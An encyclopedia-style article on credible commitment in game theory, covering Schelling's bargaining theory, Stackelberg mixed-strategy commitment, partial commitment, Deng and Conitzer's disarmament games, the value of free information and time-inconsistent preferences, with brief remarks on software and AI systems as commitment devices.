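# Credible commitment through verifiable software and restriction of one's own options

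## Games, threats and what makes a commitment credible

A person, firm, state or machine makes a commitment when it settles in advance how it will behave, usually by giving up options. The commitment is credible when others have reason to expect that behaviour. A builder who signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery makes a commitment, and so does an army that burns the bridge it would need for a retreat. Economists and political scientists have studied such acts since the 1950s, mostly in connection with bargaining and deterrence, because it is odd that having fewer options can help. Computer scientists became interested later because a program can itself be the commitment. Its owner can show it to others and then leave it to run.

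The tools for analyzing credible commitment come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Each player in a game has a strategy set, which contains all the strategies open to that player. A strategy is a complete plan. It can be a single act or a rule that covers everything the player might observe along the way ("pay if the goods arrive, otherwise sue"). A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, as when a goalkeeper dives left half the time. The players' strategies together determine the outcome, and each player's payoff is a number that measures how good that outcome is for that player.

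A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for using it to predict behaviour. If everybody believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting against it, which would make the prediction false.

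The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). The first number in each cell is the payoff to player 1, who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to player 2, who picks the column.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets one more by defecting, whatever player 2 does: 4 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated. Moving from the bottom right cell to the top left would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off and at least one better off, but neither player can make this change alone.

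Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a case with the same structure, in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and cleaning the other town's at nothing. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each counts 30,000. But a fund that cleans its own streets while the other gives to the climate counts 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so both end up cleaning streets.

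Other games have several equilibria. In one of Myerson's examples, two people can each be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each, while a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium because a player who switched to aggression would get 40 instead of 50. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to friendliness would get 0 instead of 20. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player is friendly with probability two thirds. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect of each other as well as on the payoffs.

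A table also leaves out the order of events, which a game tree shows when players move in turn. Each fork belongs to one player, each branch is a move, and each end-point gives the payoffs. The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction. The analyst works out what the player at each of the last forks would choose, then steps back one fork and works out what the player there, knowing what comes next, would do. This yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the tree, including points that play never reaches.

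### An empty threat

Those unreached points matter as soon as someone makes a threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with a small game. Player 2 has a coin, worth 1 to whoever ends up with it, which he may keep or hand to player 1. Player 1 then decides whether to trigger a nuclear disaster that ruins them both.

Player 1 would like to threaten to blow them both up unless player 2 gives her the coin. Backward induction shows why this threat fails. If player 2 keeps the coin, she can either accept a payoff of 0 or choose ruin, and she will accept 0. Player 2 knows this, so he keeps the coin, and the outcome is (0,1).

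Nash equilibrium by itself does not rule the threat out. If player 2 hands over the coin and player 1 plans to trigger the disaster only if he keeps it, neither gains by changing strategy alone. He would suffer the disaster if he kept the coin, and she already gets the coin. Her plan to destroy the world doesn't affect her payoff as long as he hands it over. Subgame perfection rules this equilibrium out because it also requires her plan to be optimal if he keeps the coin, and in that case she would not carry it out.

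The result changes if, before play starts, player 1 sets up a device that triggers the disaster automatically unless she receives the coin, and player 2 knows about it. Player 2 must then choose between giving up the coin, for a payoff of 0, and ruin. He gives it up, so the payoffs are (1,0) and the disaster never happens.

Player 1 has gained by removing her option of doing nothing when player 2 refuses. Her gain comes entirely at his expense, because there is still only one coin.

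### Schelling's account

The American economist Thomas Schelling made this sort of manoeuvre a subject of study. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's treatise on game theory, rather than the book itself. He then spent five years working on the Marshall Plan and foreign aid before he could do much with the idea. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) was the result, and it became the second chapter of his 1960 book. The essay's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

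Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player commits by visibly and irreversibly lowering some of her own payoffs, so that the action she wants others to expect becomes the one she would choose. Suppose the disaster in the coin game would lower player 1's payoff by ten. If she arranges to forfeit eleven whenever she fails to retaliate, then she prefers to retaliate after a refusal, and her threat is credible. A forfeit of nine would not change her choice and would only expose her to a loss. Landis and Schwartzbach treat the disaster as infinitely bad, so no finite forfeit is large enough and she has to remove the option of not retaliating.

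Schelling describes several ways to make a commitment credible. A driver who wants the right of way can go too fast to stop. A government can hand the decision to an ally whose resolve nobody doubts. A shopkeeper can put a plate-glass window in front of his wares, so that nobody can reach them without making a scene.

Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what coalitions of players could secure by agreement, and assumed that agreements would hold. Myerson argues that Schelling's book helped change the field's direction. He cites Reinhard Selten, later one of the main architects of modern equilibrium theory, who noted in 1964 that Schelling had asked how people commit themselves to promises and threats, a question the older approach assumed away.

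### Announcements, threats and promises

Announcing what one will do does not by itself change the game. Schelling contrasted talk with moves, which provide evidence that speech does not because they involve a loss or a risk or narrow one's later choices. An announcement can still be useful when it only reports what the speaker would want to do anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police. Schelling suggested calling that a warning and reserving "threat" for a declared response that the speaker would rather not carry out when the time came, such as shooting the trespasser.

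Commitment is especially useful for making threats. Unlike an ordinary commitment, which fixes what a player will do, a threat fixes how she will respond to what someone else does. If the threat succeeds, she never has to carry it out, so it can seem to have no downside.

Schelling disagreed with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about which threats a rational person should take seriously. They held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the person making it. Schelling argued that once the threat is binding, the target compares his own two payoffs and picks the larger, regardless of what the other side would suffer. The coin game supports him, since the disaster there is as bad for player 1 as for player 2. He did allow one exception. If the target might make a mistake or misjudge the payoffs, the threatener may have to carry out the threat, and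 how much that would hurt her becomes a good reason not to make it.

A promise binds the speaker to something the other side wants. In Schelling's treatment, promises and threats differ in who can cancel the commitment. The recipient of a promise can insist on it or waive it. A threat must bind the threatener in a way that its target cannot undo, because once the threat has failed, both would be glad to drop it. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation because it lets the corporation make promises that others can enforce. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money.

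A promise can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it has the right conditions. If player 1 moves first and player 2 cannot bind himself, he will defect whatever she does, so she defects too and each gets 1. When he can bind himself to cooperate only if she has cooperated, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and both get 3. If he promised to cooperate unconditionally, she would defect and get 4, leaving him with 0. Schelling analyzed a game with the same structure in 1956 and found that one enforceable promise is enough when the players move in turn, but both must be able to promise when they move at once.

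Threats and promises tend to come together. Schelling imagined a man with six bullets in his gun holding up twenty others. They can make him surrender by visibly committing to rush him, but he also needs some assurance that they will not kill him once he puts the gun down. The coin game also contains an implicit promise. Player 2 hands over the coin because he expects that the disaster will not follow if he does. He needs no pledge of this because player 1 does not want the disaster either.

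### Three conditions

Schelling's examples suggest that a commitment works only if it binds the party making it and the other side sees it before committing itself.

Binding oneself is difficult, as Schelling's best-known illustration shows. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he can honestly refuse it. If he had staked only $3,000, a seller who knew the figures could still hold out for nearly $17,000. A commitment that someone else can renegotiate is also weaker the easier that person is to reach. Here, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten, if he refuses, to sell at $16,000 so that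 the bet never pays.

A commitment that nobody else knows about only reduces the flexibility of whoever made it. To know about it, others need evidence, and a message alone may not provide it. Schelling observed that a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so. Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. If the commanders obey, the letter is a threat that is carried out automatically. But the letters are secret. The possibility of retaliation may still deter an attacker, but he cannot respond to what a particular letter orders without knowing its contents.

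The last factor is timing, which people forget most easily. Schelling pictured a society in which the words "cross my heart" make a promise absolutely binding. The buyer or seller who makes the first such offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by post, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can back down and the sale fails. Committing first also protects people from threats. Schelling gives the example of police officers who carry numbered tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver has nothing left to concede, so threatening him is pointless.

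Schelling thought it remarkable that persons and nations have no simple, universal way of making commitments like these and had to rely on bets, reputations and burnt bridges. Software comes closer to the "cross my heart" society, because its owner can hand out copies of a program, let others inspect it, and leave it to run without her. A smart contract is a public program on a blockchain that runs outside its creator's control once she has deployed it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, treat such contracts as a way to commit to reactions as well as to plain actions. For code that stays on a private machine, secure hardware can sign a statement of what is running. But people can sometimes inspect a program without understanding it. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that AI systems produced by large-scale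 training may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are.

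## How removing one's own options can raise one's payoff

Player 1 won the coin with a threat, which she made credible by deleting her option of doing nothing. Deleting an option can also raise a player's payoff without a threat, even if it was the player's best option. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with a small game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
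| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up strictly dominates Down, meaning it gives player 1 a higher payoff in every column (1 instead of 0, and 3 instead of 2). Player 2 prefers Left against Up and Right against Down. If they move at the same time, player 2 expects Up and plays Left, so each gets 1. This is the game's only equilibrium.

Now suppose player 1 removes Up before play starts and player 2 sees her do it. He expects Down, so he plays Right, and she gets 2. Announcing that she will play Down would not work, because she would still want to play Up.

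If player 2 had kept playing Left, losing Up would have lowered player 1's payoff by one point. His switch from Left to Right raises her payoff by two points in either row, so she ends up one point ahead. Her whole gain comes from his changed reply. The same is true in any game, because removing some of a player's options can't improve the best payoff available to her if the other players' behaviour stays the same.

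Player 1 can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let p be the probability that she plays Up. Player 2 then expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he plays Right whenever p is below one half. When he plays Right, her expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A commitment to play Up with probability 0.49 therefore gives her 2.49. At exactly one half he is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour, as game theorists usually assume. Without that assumption she has no best commitment, because she can always improve on a p below one half by moving closer to it, but she can still get as close to 2.5 as she likes. Player 2 is worse off at one half, where he expects 0.5 instead of 1.

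Player 2 must know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If player 1 tossed a coin and then publicly committed to the resulting action, player 2 would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and player 1 would average only 1.5.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes the commitment and responds. Security patrols fit this model well because an attacker can watch for weeks and learn how often guards check each entrance without learning where they will be tomorrow. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lists systems built on this model since 2007 for protecting airports, assigning air marshals to flights, patrolling ports, inspecting transit fares and catching poachers.

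### What a leader can count on

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader facing a single follower does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player their part, and neither gains by disobeying.

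Suppose the mediator in a correlated equilibrium tells the follower to play Right. From this he can infer how likely the leader is to play each of her actions, and Right must be his best reply to those odds, or he would disobey. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over the recommendations he might receive, so at least one recommendation gives her that average or more. If she commits to the odds he would have inferred from that recommendation, his best reply is the action the mediator would have recommended, and she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. A Nash equilibrium is the special case of a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations carry no information about what the other player will do.

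The follower may have several best replies to the leader's probabilities, but she can usually shift those probabilities slightly so that the reply she wants becomes his only best one. This fails when, for example, two of his actions are equally good for him whatever she does. Her possible payoffs then form an interval, and its upper end is at least as high as her payoff in her best correlated equilibrium.

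The theorem depends on the leader being able to commit to a mixed strategy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a leader who must name a single action can do very badly, like a child who announces which hand holds the sweet. With her best mixed commitment, she gets exactly her equilibrium payoff, so she gains nothing from going first.

Mixing also matters outside zero-sum games. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, setting aside games with special ties, a leader whose best commitment is a single action gets no more than she could in a Nash equilibrium. If another action would give her a higher payoff against the follower's reply, she could gain by committing to play it with a probability too small to change his reply, so the single action would not have been her best commitment. In Conitzer's game, committing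 to Down gives the leader more than the equilibrium does, and committing to an even mixture gives her still more.

*Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) studies a sender who knows something a receiver does not and may be able to commit in advance to a rule for reporting it. When there are finitely many actions and possible facts, the sender gains from commitment, in all but exceptional cases, only if he also gains from randomizing his reports.

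A computer can find the best mixed commitment quickly by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the mixed strategy that gives the leader her highest payoff while keeping that action a best reply, and the computer then picks the best of the results. In Conitzer's game, Left is a best reply when p is at least one half, and the leader's highest payoff is then 1, at p = 1. Right is a best reply when p is at most one half, and her highest payoff is then 2.5. No comparably fast general method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with only two players.

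With two followers, the leader loses her guarantee. Suppose she and two followers each choose one of two cafés. The followers care only about meeting each other, while the leader gets 1 if at least one of them comes to her café and 0 otherwise. If all three choose at the same time, then in equilibrium either both followers go to the same café, where the leader joins them and gets 1, or each follower tosses a coin, which gives her a three-quarters chance of company. Her expected payoff is therefore at least 0.75.

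If she now commits to the north café while the followers watch, they can both still go south. Neither gains by going north alone, so this is an equilibrium between them, and she gets 0. If they responded to every commitment by choosing the café that was worse for her, her best commitment would be a coin toss, with an expected payoff of 0.5. They could equally well both go north, but she cannot make them do so, even by slightly changing her probabilities, because each follower cares only about where the other goes.

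### How much commitment is worth

The leader's gain varies enormously between games. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measure the benefit of committing to a single action, the benefit of committing to a mixed strategy, and how much the second commitment adds to the first. They calculate how large these values can become in various classes of games, and their averages over randomly drawn games. In Conitzer's game, the three values, expressed as ratios, are 2, 2.5 and 1.25.

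Small changes to that game show that the first two ratios have no upper limit. If the outcome (Up, Left) gave player 1 a payoff of 0.01 instead of 1, Up would still dominate, but committing to Down would multiply her payoff by 200. The advantage of mixing can be just as large. A guard who must announce which of ten doors she will watch never catches a thief who hears the announcement. If she commits to choosing a door at random, she catches him one time in ten.

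Commitment can also help the follower. In the version of the Traveler's Dilemma that Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss, two agents provide a service together and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower of the two levels, and whoever chose the lower one gets a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. Each wants to undercut the other by one, so in the only equilibrium both choose 0 and get 2. If one agent commits to 7, the other's best reply is 6, which gives the leader 6 and the follower 10. In the original version of the game, according to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, the best mixed commitment gives leader and follower equal payoffs and brings them close to their best joint outcome.

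### Keeping some options

A player may be able to give up some of her strategies without fixing exactly what she will do. In the commitment games that Renou introduced in 2009, players first announce subsets of actions that they will stay within, and then they play. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that such restrictions can lead to better equilibria when ruling out a threat encourages others to cooperate.

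When both players in a game restrict their own actions, a player may want to keep more than one action even if she could commit to a single one. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied such games. As *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) describes their work, the additional actions make it credible that she will punish the other player for deviating.

Bizzotto and colleagues study a leader with less freedom, who publicly picks one subset of her actions from a fixed menu. She and the follower then choose actions at the same time, and hers must come from that subset. In one of their examples, two firms choose quantities, and a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x − xy − 0.6x². Without commitment, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.12. If the leader could commit to any quantity, she would choose 1, the rival would produce nothing, and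 she would earn 0.4.

Suppose she can only commit to producing either less than 1.5 or at least 1.5. She picks the higher range and produces exactly 1.5, for a profit of 0.15. Once the rival has stayed out, she would rather produce less, but her commitment prevents it. An earlier result by Bade, Haeringer and Renou covers cases like this, where a player keeps an unbroken range of quantities. In equilibrium, such a player either produces what she would have produced in some equilibrium without commitment, or produces at one end of the range and would like to go beyond it.

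Some menus of commitments can leave the leader worse off than if she could not commit. Suppose she must restrict herself either to quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, or to all other quantities, including 1/8. If she chooses the second set, the rival may expect her to produce only 1/8 and respond by producing about 0.73, rather than the 5/11 he would produce without commitment. Her best response would be about 0.23, but she has ruled that out. The best quantity she has left is 1/8, as he expected, and she earns about 0.02. To avoid this, she chooses the first set and produces 1/3, which earns her about 0.08, compared with 0.12 if nobody could commit.

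In a second equilibrium of this example she does get 0.12, so the problem arises partly from what the players expect. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that she gets at least her lowest payoff from simultaneous play if the menu divides her quantities into unbroken ranges that do not overlap. The same is true if the menu lets her decline to commit.

Conitzer examines another kind of partial commitment, in which the follower can see which group of actions the leader uses but not which action within that group. In his example, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column.

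| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row a dominates the others, so without commitment the follower plays B and the leader gets 2. If the follower could observe everything, the leader would commit to playing a and b half the time each. This makes A one of his best replies and gives her 6.5. Suppose instead that he cannot tell a from b, or c from d, but can see how often she plays c or d. She can no longer credibly promise to play b, because she would always play a instead and he would never know. Her best plan is to play a and d half the time each. The follower is then indifferent and chooses A half the time, and she gets 3.5.

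Conitzer constructs games showing that a small amount of commitment power can be worth almost everything or almost nothing. In one, the follower chooses a numbered room or stays at home. The leader wants him to come, but if he does, she slightly prefers to pick the same room and catch him. Without commitment, he expects her to try this and stays at home, so she gets 0. If she can show that she will stay out of even one room, he goes there, and she gets nearly her highest possible payoff. In another game, full commitment is worth almost 1 because the leader can promise to play all her actions equally often. But if the follower cannot tell even two of them apart, she will only ever play the better of the two. He exploits this, and her payoff falls almost to zero.

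To see what is typical, Conitzer generated games with random payoffs, 1,000 for each combination of game size and number of groups. The calculations allow the leader to set up a trusted mediator, so the starting point, with all the leader's actions in one group, is the best correlated equilibrium. Dividing the actions into two distinguishable groups produced most of the value of full commitment. Conitzer has no proof of this pattern, and games with independent random payoffs may not resemble the conflicts in which people or machines try to commit.

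### Why restricting oneself fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by being the only one to restrict her options. If she deletes Defect, she is in effect promising to cooperate unconditionally, and the other player will respond by defecting. The leader in Conitzer's game also had a dominant strategy, but she could change the follower's reply by giving it up because he, unlike the other player here, had no dominant strategy of his own.

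A partial restriction works no better. If a player defects with probability p and the other player with probability q, the formula for the first player's expected payoff in *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) simplifies to 3 + p − 3q. If player 1 promises to defect no more than half the time, player 2 still always defects, so her payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 while his rises from 1 to 2.5. In general, reducing her maximum probability of defecting by d lowers her payoff by d and raises his by 3d.

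The restriction therefore lowers a player's payoff if only that player adopts it, but raises it if the other player does the same. If both lower their maximum by d, each gains 2d. This is difficult to arrange because one of them has to go first.

### Disarming in turns

Deng and Conitzer propose disarmament games, in which players take turns permanently removing some of their own strategies until one player chooses to remove none. They then play the game that is left. This approach works when each player can respond if the other stops halfway. Deng and Conitzer add a third action, Painful, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoff.

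| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Defect still dominates for both players, and the only equilibrium still gives each of them 1. If player 1 removes Defect and player 2 keeps it, he will defect and she will play Painful, which gives her 0.5 instead of the 0 she would get from Cooperate. He would also get 0.5. If he removes Defect too, Cooperate is the best remaining action for both players, and each gets 3. The threat of Painful therefore leads him to remove Defect, even though neither player ends up using Painful. Because she can foresee this, she is willing to remove Defect first.

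Deng and Conitzer turn this into a general test. A player's security level is the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. A sequence of removals can lead to a given outcome in a Nash equilibrium exactly when, at each turn, the player who moves has a security level no higher than her payoff from that outcome. If she then leaves the agreed path, her opponent stops removing options and holds her to that level. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the test fails after one step. Once player 1 has removed Defect, player 2 can guarantee himself 4, more than the 3 he would get from cooperation. With Painful available, he can guarantee himself only 0.5.

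The test uses Nash equilibrium, which permits empty threats like the one in the coin game. Keeping a deserter's payoff low might reduce the opponent's own payoff, so the opponent might not do it. This problem does not arise in the example with Painful, because after player 1's step the punishment is each player's best action. But the general result does not guarantee this, and Deng and Conitzer leave other solution concepts to later work.

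Cooperation becomes possible in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the players can take turns lowering their maximum probabilities of defecting in small steps. If player 1 lowers hers by a small amount d and player 2 then stops making cuts, player 1 loses only d from her latest cut and can stop too.

This does not yet explain why anyone would take the last step. That step harms the player who takes it and brings nothing in return, so if both players know which step is the last, nobody takes it. The step before it then becomes the last, and by the same reasoning nobody takes that one or any earlier one. Cooperation breaks down in the same way when players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times.

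Deng and Conitzer's solution is to toss a biased coin after every step. With probability δ, the disarmament ends and the players play the game with their current limits. Otherwise it continues, so neither player ever knows that a step will be the last. On each turn, a player multiplies his or her limit by a fixed factor k between 0 and 1.

Suppose both limits are equal and player 1 lowers hers by d, which reduces her payoff by d. With probability 1 − δ, player 2 gets his turn and makes an equal cut, which raises her payoff by 3d. Her cut is worthwhile if 3(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ can be at most two thirds. Player 2 gets slightly less in return for his cut, because player 1's limit is already lower than his and so her next cut is only k times as large as his. He therefore needs 3k(1 − δ) to be at least 1, which rules out cutting too much at once.

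If the coin ends the process with probability one tenth and each step halves a limit, player 1 expects about 2.43 and player 2 about 2.76, compared with 1 each if they don't disarm. If the probability is one hundredth, they expect about 2.93 and 2.97. Both payoffs approach 3 as the probability approaches zero.

The general theorem resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, which states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any combination of payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than his or her security level. Deng and Conitzer prove that players can do the same in a game played only once if they can lower their maximum probabilities and never know which step is the last. If the players stop after a fixed number of rounds instead of tossing a coin, some temptation remains at the end, but it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

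The players don't always end up cooperating fully. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator yields 12 instead of 4. With both limits at one half, each player could stop and expect 4, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither would lower their limit further. They can instead aim for 4 each by letting both limits approach one half. Player 1 begins by lowering hers from 1 to 8/11. If she lowered it further, player 2 could defect at once and expect more than 4.

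Planning disarmament is much harder when players can only remove whole actions. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any sequence of removals leads to a desired outcome is NP-complete, even with a limit of three steps. A proposed sequence is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is easy with one or two steps, because each player has at most one turn and must make all their removals then. It is also easy when players can lower probabilities gradually, because an efficient procedure can calculate how far each player can safely go at each step.

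Real disarmament usually removes resources. A country that scraps a missile gives up every plan that uses it. *Disarmament Games With Resource* extends the model to such cases and reaches similar conclusions. Several versions of the planning problem are NP-complete, and a result like the folk theorem holds if players can give up fractions of a resource.

Deng and Conitzer suggest that a player could limit the probability with which she takes an action by tying the restriction to an outside event. If it is cloudy 30 percent of the time and she makes it impossible for herself to defect on cloudy days, she can defect at most 70 percent of the time. The probability can also stand for a quantity, such as the share of a budget that a player may spend on weapons. Conitzer and Oesterheld think that gradual disarmament suits AI systems better than people, because programs could take turns committing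 lines of code that rule out certain mixed strategies. Each side would have to verify that the other had taken its step before taking the next one itself.

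## Why a lone decision-maker gains nothing from fewer options

Someone who chooses alone can never gain by losing options. Suppose that each option x in a set A is worth a fixed amount u(x) to her, and that she can shrink A to a smaller set B before she chooses. The best option in B is also in A, so the maximum of u over B is never greater than the maximum of u over A. Accordingly, in economists' standard model of choice, a person judges a set of options by its best element, as Gul and Pesendorfer explain in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001).

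The proof assumes that an option is worth the same whichever set it belongs to. An umbrella, for example, keeps off the rain equally well whether or not the shop also sells raincoats. In a game, this assumption can be false. In Conitzer's game, Down was worth 0 to player 1 while she could still play Up, but 2 once she had removed Up, because player 2 changed his reply. Her payoff is u(x, r(A)), where r(A) is the other player's reply to the set of options he sees. Replacing A with B changes the reply as well as the options, so she could not necessarily have had the same payoff with A.

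### Free information

A lone decision-maker doesn't lose from free information either. Suppose a collector can buy a painting for $400. It is worth $1,000 if genuine and nothing if fake, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she buys it without advice, she gains $100 on average. If an expert first tells her the truth for free, she buys it only if it is genuine. She then gains $600 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $300.

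The statistician I. J. Good published a short general proof in 1967, which Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through line by line. Let P(E) be the probability of each possible answer E, and let EU(a | E) be the expected utility of act a given that answer. Someone who acts without learning the answer must choose one act for all cases, so she gets

max over a of [ Σ P(E) × EU(a | E) ].

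Someone who learns the answer first can choose a different act each time, and expects

Σ P(E) × [ max over a of EU(a | E) ].

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because for each answer the best act is at least as good as any act chosen in advance. The two amounts are equal only if one act is best whatever the answer.

The statistician Leonard Savage had already given the intuition: "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). The collector who hears from the expert can still follow either of her old plans, buying or not buying, and gains a third, buying only if the painting is genuine. The result about information is therefore the same as the result about options, with plans as the options.

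David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s extended this to comparisons between two sources of information. If one source is the other with random noise added, as a blurred X-ray is to a sharp one, everyone does at least as well with the original source, whatever they have at stake. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if everyone does at least as well with one source in every decision problem, the other source is a noisy version of it.

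Good's two formulas contain the same probabilities and expected utilities, so his argument assumes that learning the answer changes neither how likely each answer is nor what each act leads to. Schwarz gives an everyday example where this assumption fails. A reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography can find out for free who the villain is, but she reasonably declines because knowing would spoil the novel.

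Another player can make the assumption false without any such direct effect. Wheeler reproduces a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two states are equally likely. The table gives the payoffs in one state, with a free parameter in Osborne's version set to 0.1. In the other state, the Middle and Right columns swap places.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
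| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

If neither player knows the state, player 2 plays Left, which is his best choice against both Top and Bottom. Against Bottom, Left gives him 2, while Middle and Right each average 1.5. Player 1 therefore plays Bottom, and each gets 2. Now suppose player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows he has. He will play Right in the state shown and Middle in the other. Player 1 would then get 0 from Bottom, so she plays Top and gets 1, while player 2 gets 0.3.

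If player 1 had kept the same action, the information would have raised player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 against Bottom, and from 0.2 to 0.3 against Top. He loses because she switches from Bottom to Top, whereas Good's proof assumes that only his own act changes. Savage's advice to ignore the observation doesn't help him either, because once he knows the state, he would rather not play Left, and she knows it. He could get back to 2 by removing Middle and Right in front of her. If he had learned the state in secret, he would have got 3.

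Used-car dealers have a similar problem, which George Akerlof analyzed in 1970. Buyers know that a dealer can tell the good cars from the bad, so they won't pay full value even for a good car. Dealers now address this by certifying cars and offering warranties. Wheeler points out that the market would also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

Information can have almost any effect in games. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which it helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The only exception they found is zero-sum games in which the players start with the same beliefs. A player may therefore prefer not to know something. For example, in a game where moving first is an advantage, the second mover is worse off for seeing the first move (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues,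 2014, *Value of information in noncooperative games*).

Wheeler argues that free information can hurt people choosing alone if they can't put a single number on a probability. He would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, and he would want at least 90 to sell one. Suppose somebody with those prices owns a different ticket, which pays 100 euros if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 50 euros to her, because the coin makes the odds even whatever Germany's chances are. Once she sees the coin, the ticket is a bet either on Germany or against it, and in both cases she would want at least 90 to sell it. If someone offers her 60, she accepts before the toss but refuses after seeing the coin. By her earlier valuation, looking costs her 10 euros. Good's proof doesn't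 cover her, because she has no single expected utility to maximize.

### Preferences that change

People restrict their own options even when nobody else is involved. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) begins with that episode and explains it by the way people discount the future.

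Suppose a person gives full weight to money she gets today, a weight of 0.5 to money she gets tomorrow and 0.4 to money she gets in two days. On Monday she compares $10 on Tuesday with $15 on Wednesday. By her weights they are worth 5 and 6, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday the $10 is worth 10 and the $15 only 7.5, so she takes the $10, although she has learned nothing new since Monday. On Monday she would have removed the $10 from Tuesday's options if she could.

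Strotz proved that this cannot happen to someone who discounts at a constant rate, meaning that each day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor k. On Monday she compares 10k with 15k², and on Tuesday 10 with 15k, which is the same comparison divided by k. He saw no reason to expect that people generally discount this way. Someone who discounts differently and realizes it can either precommit, by making her later choice irrevocable or arranging a penalty for departing from her plan, or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow.

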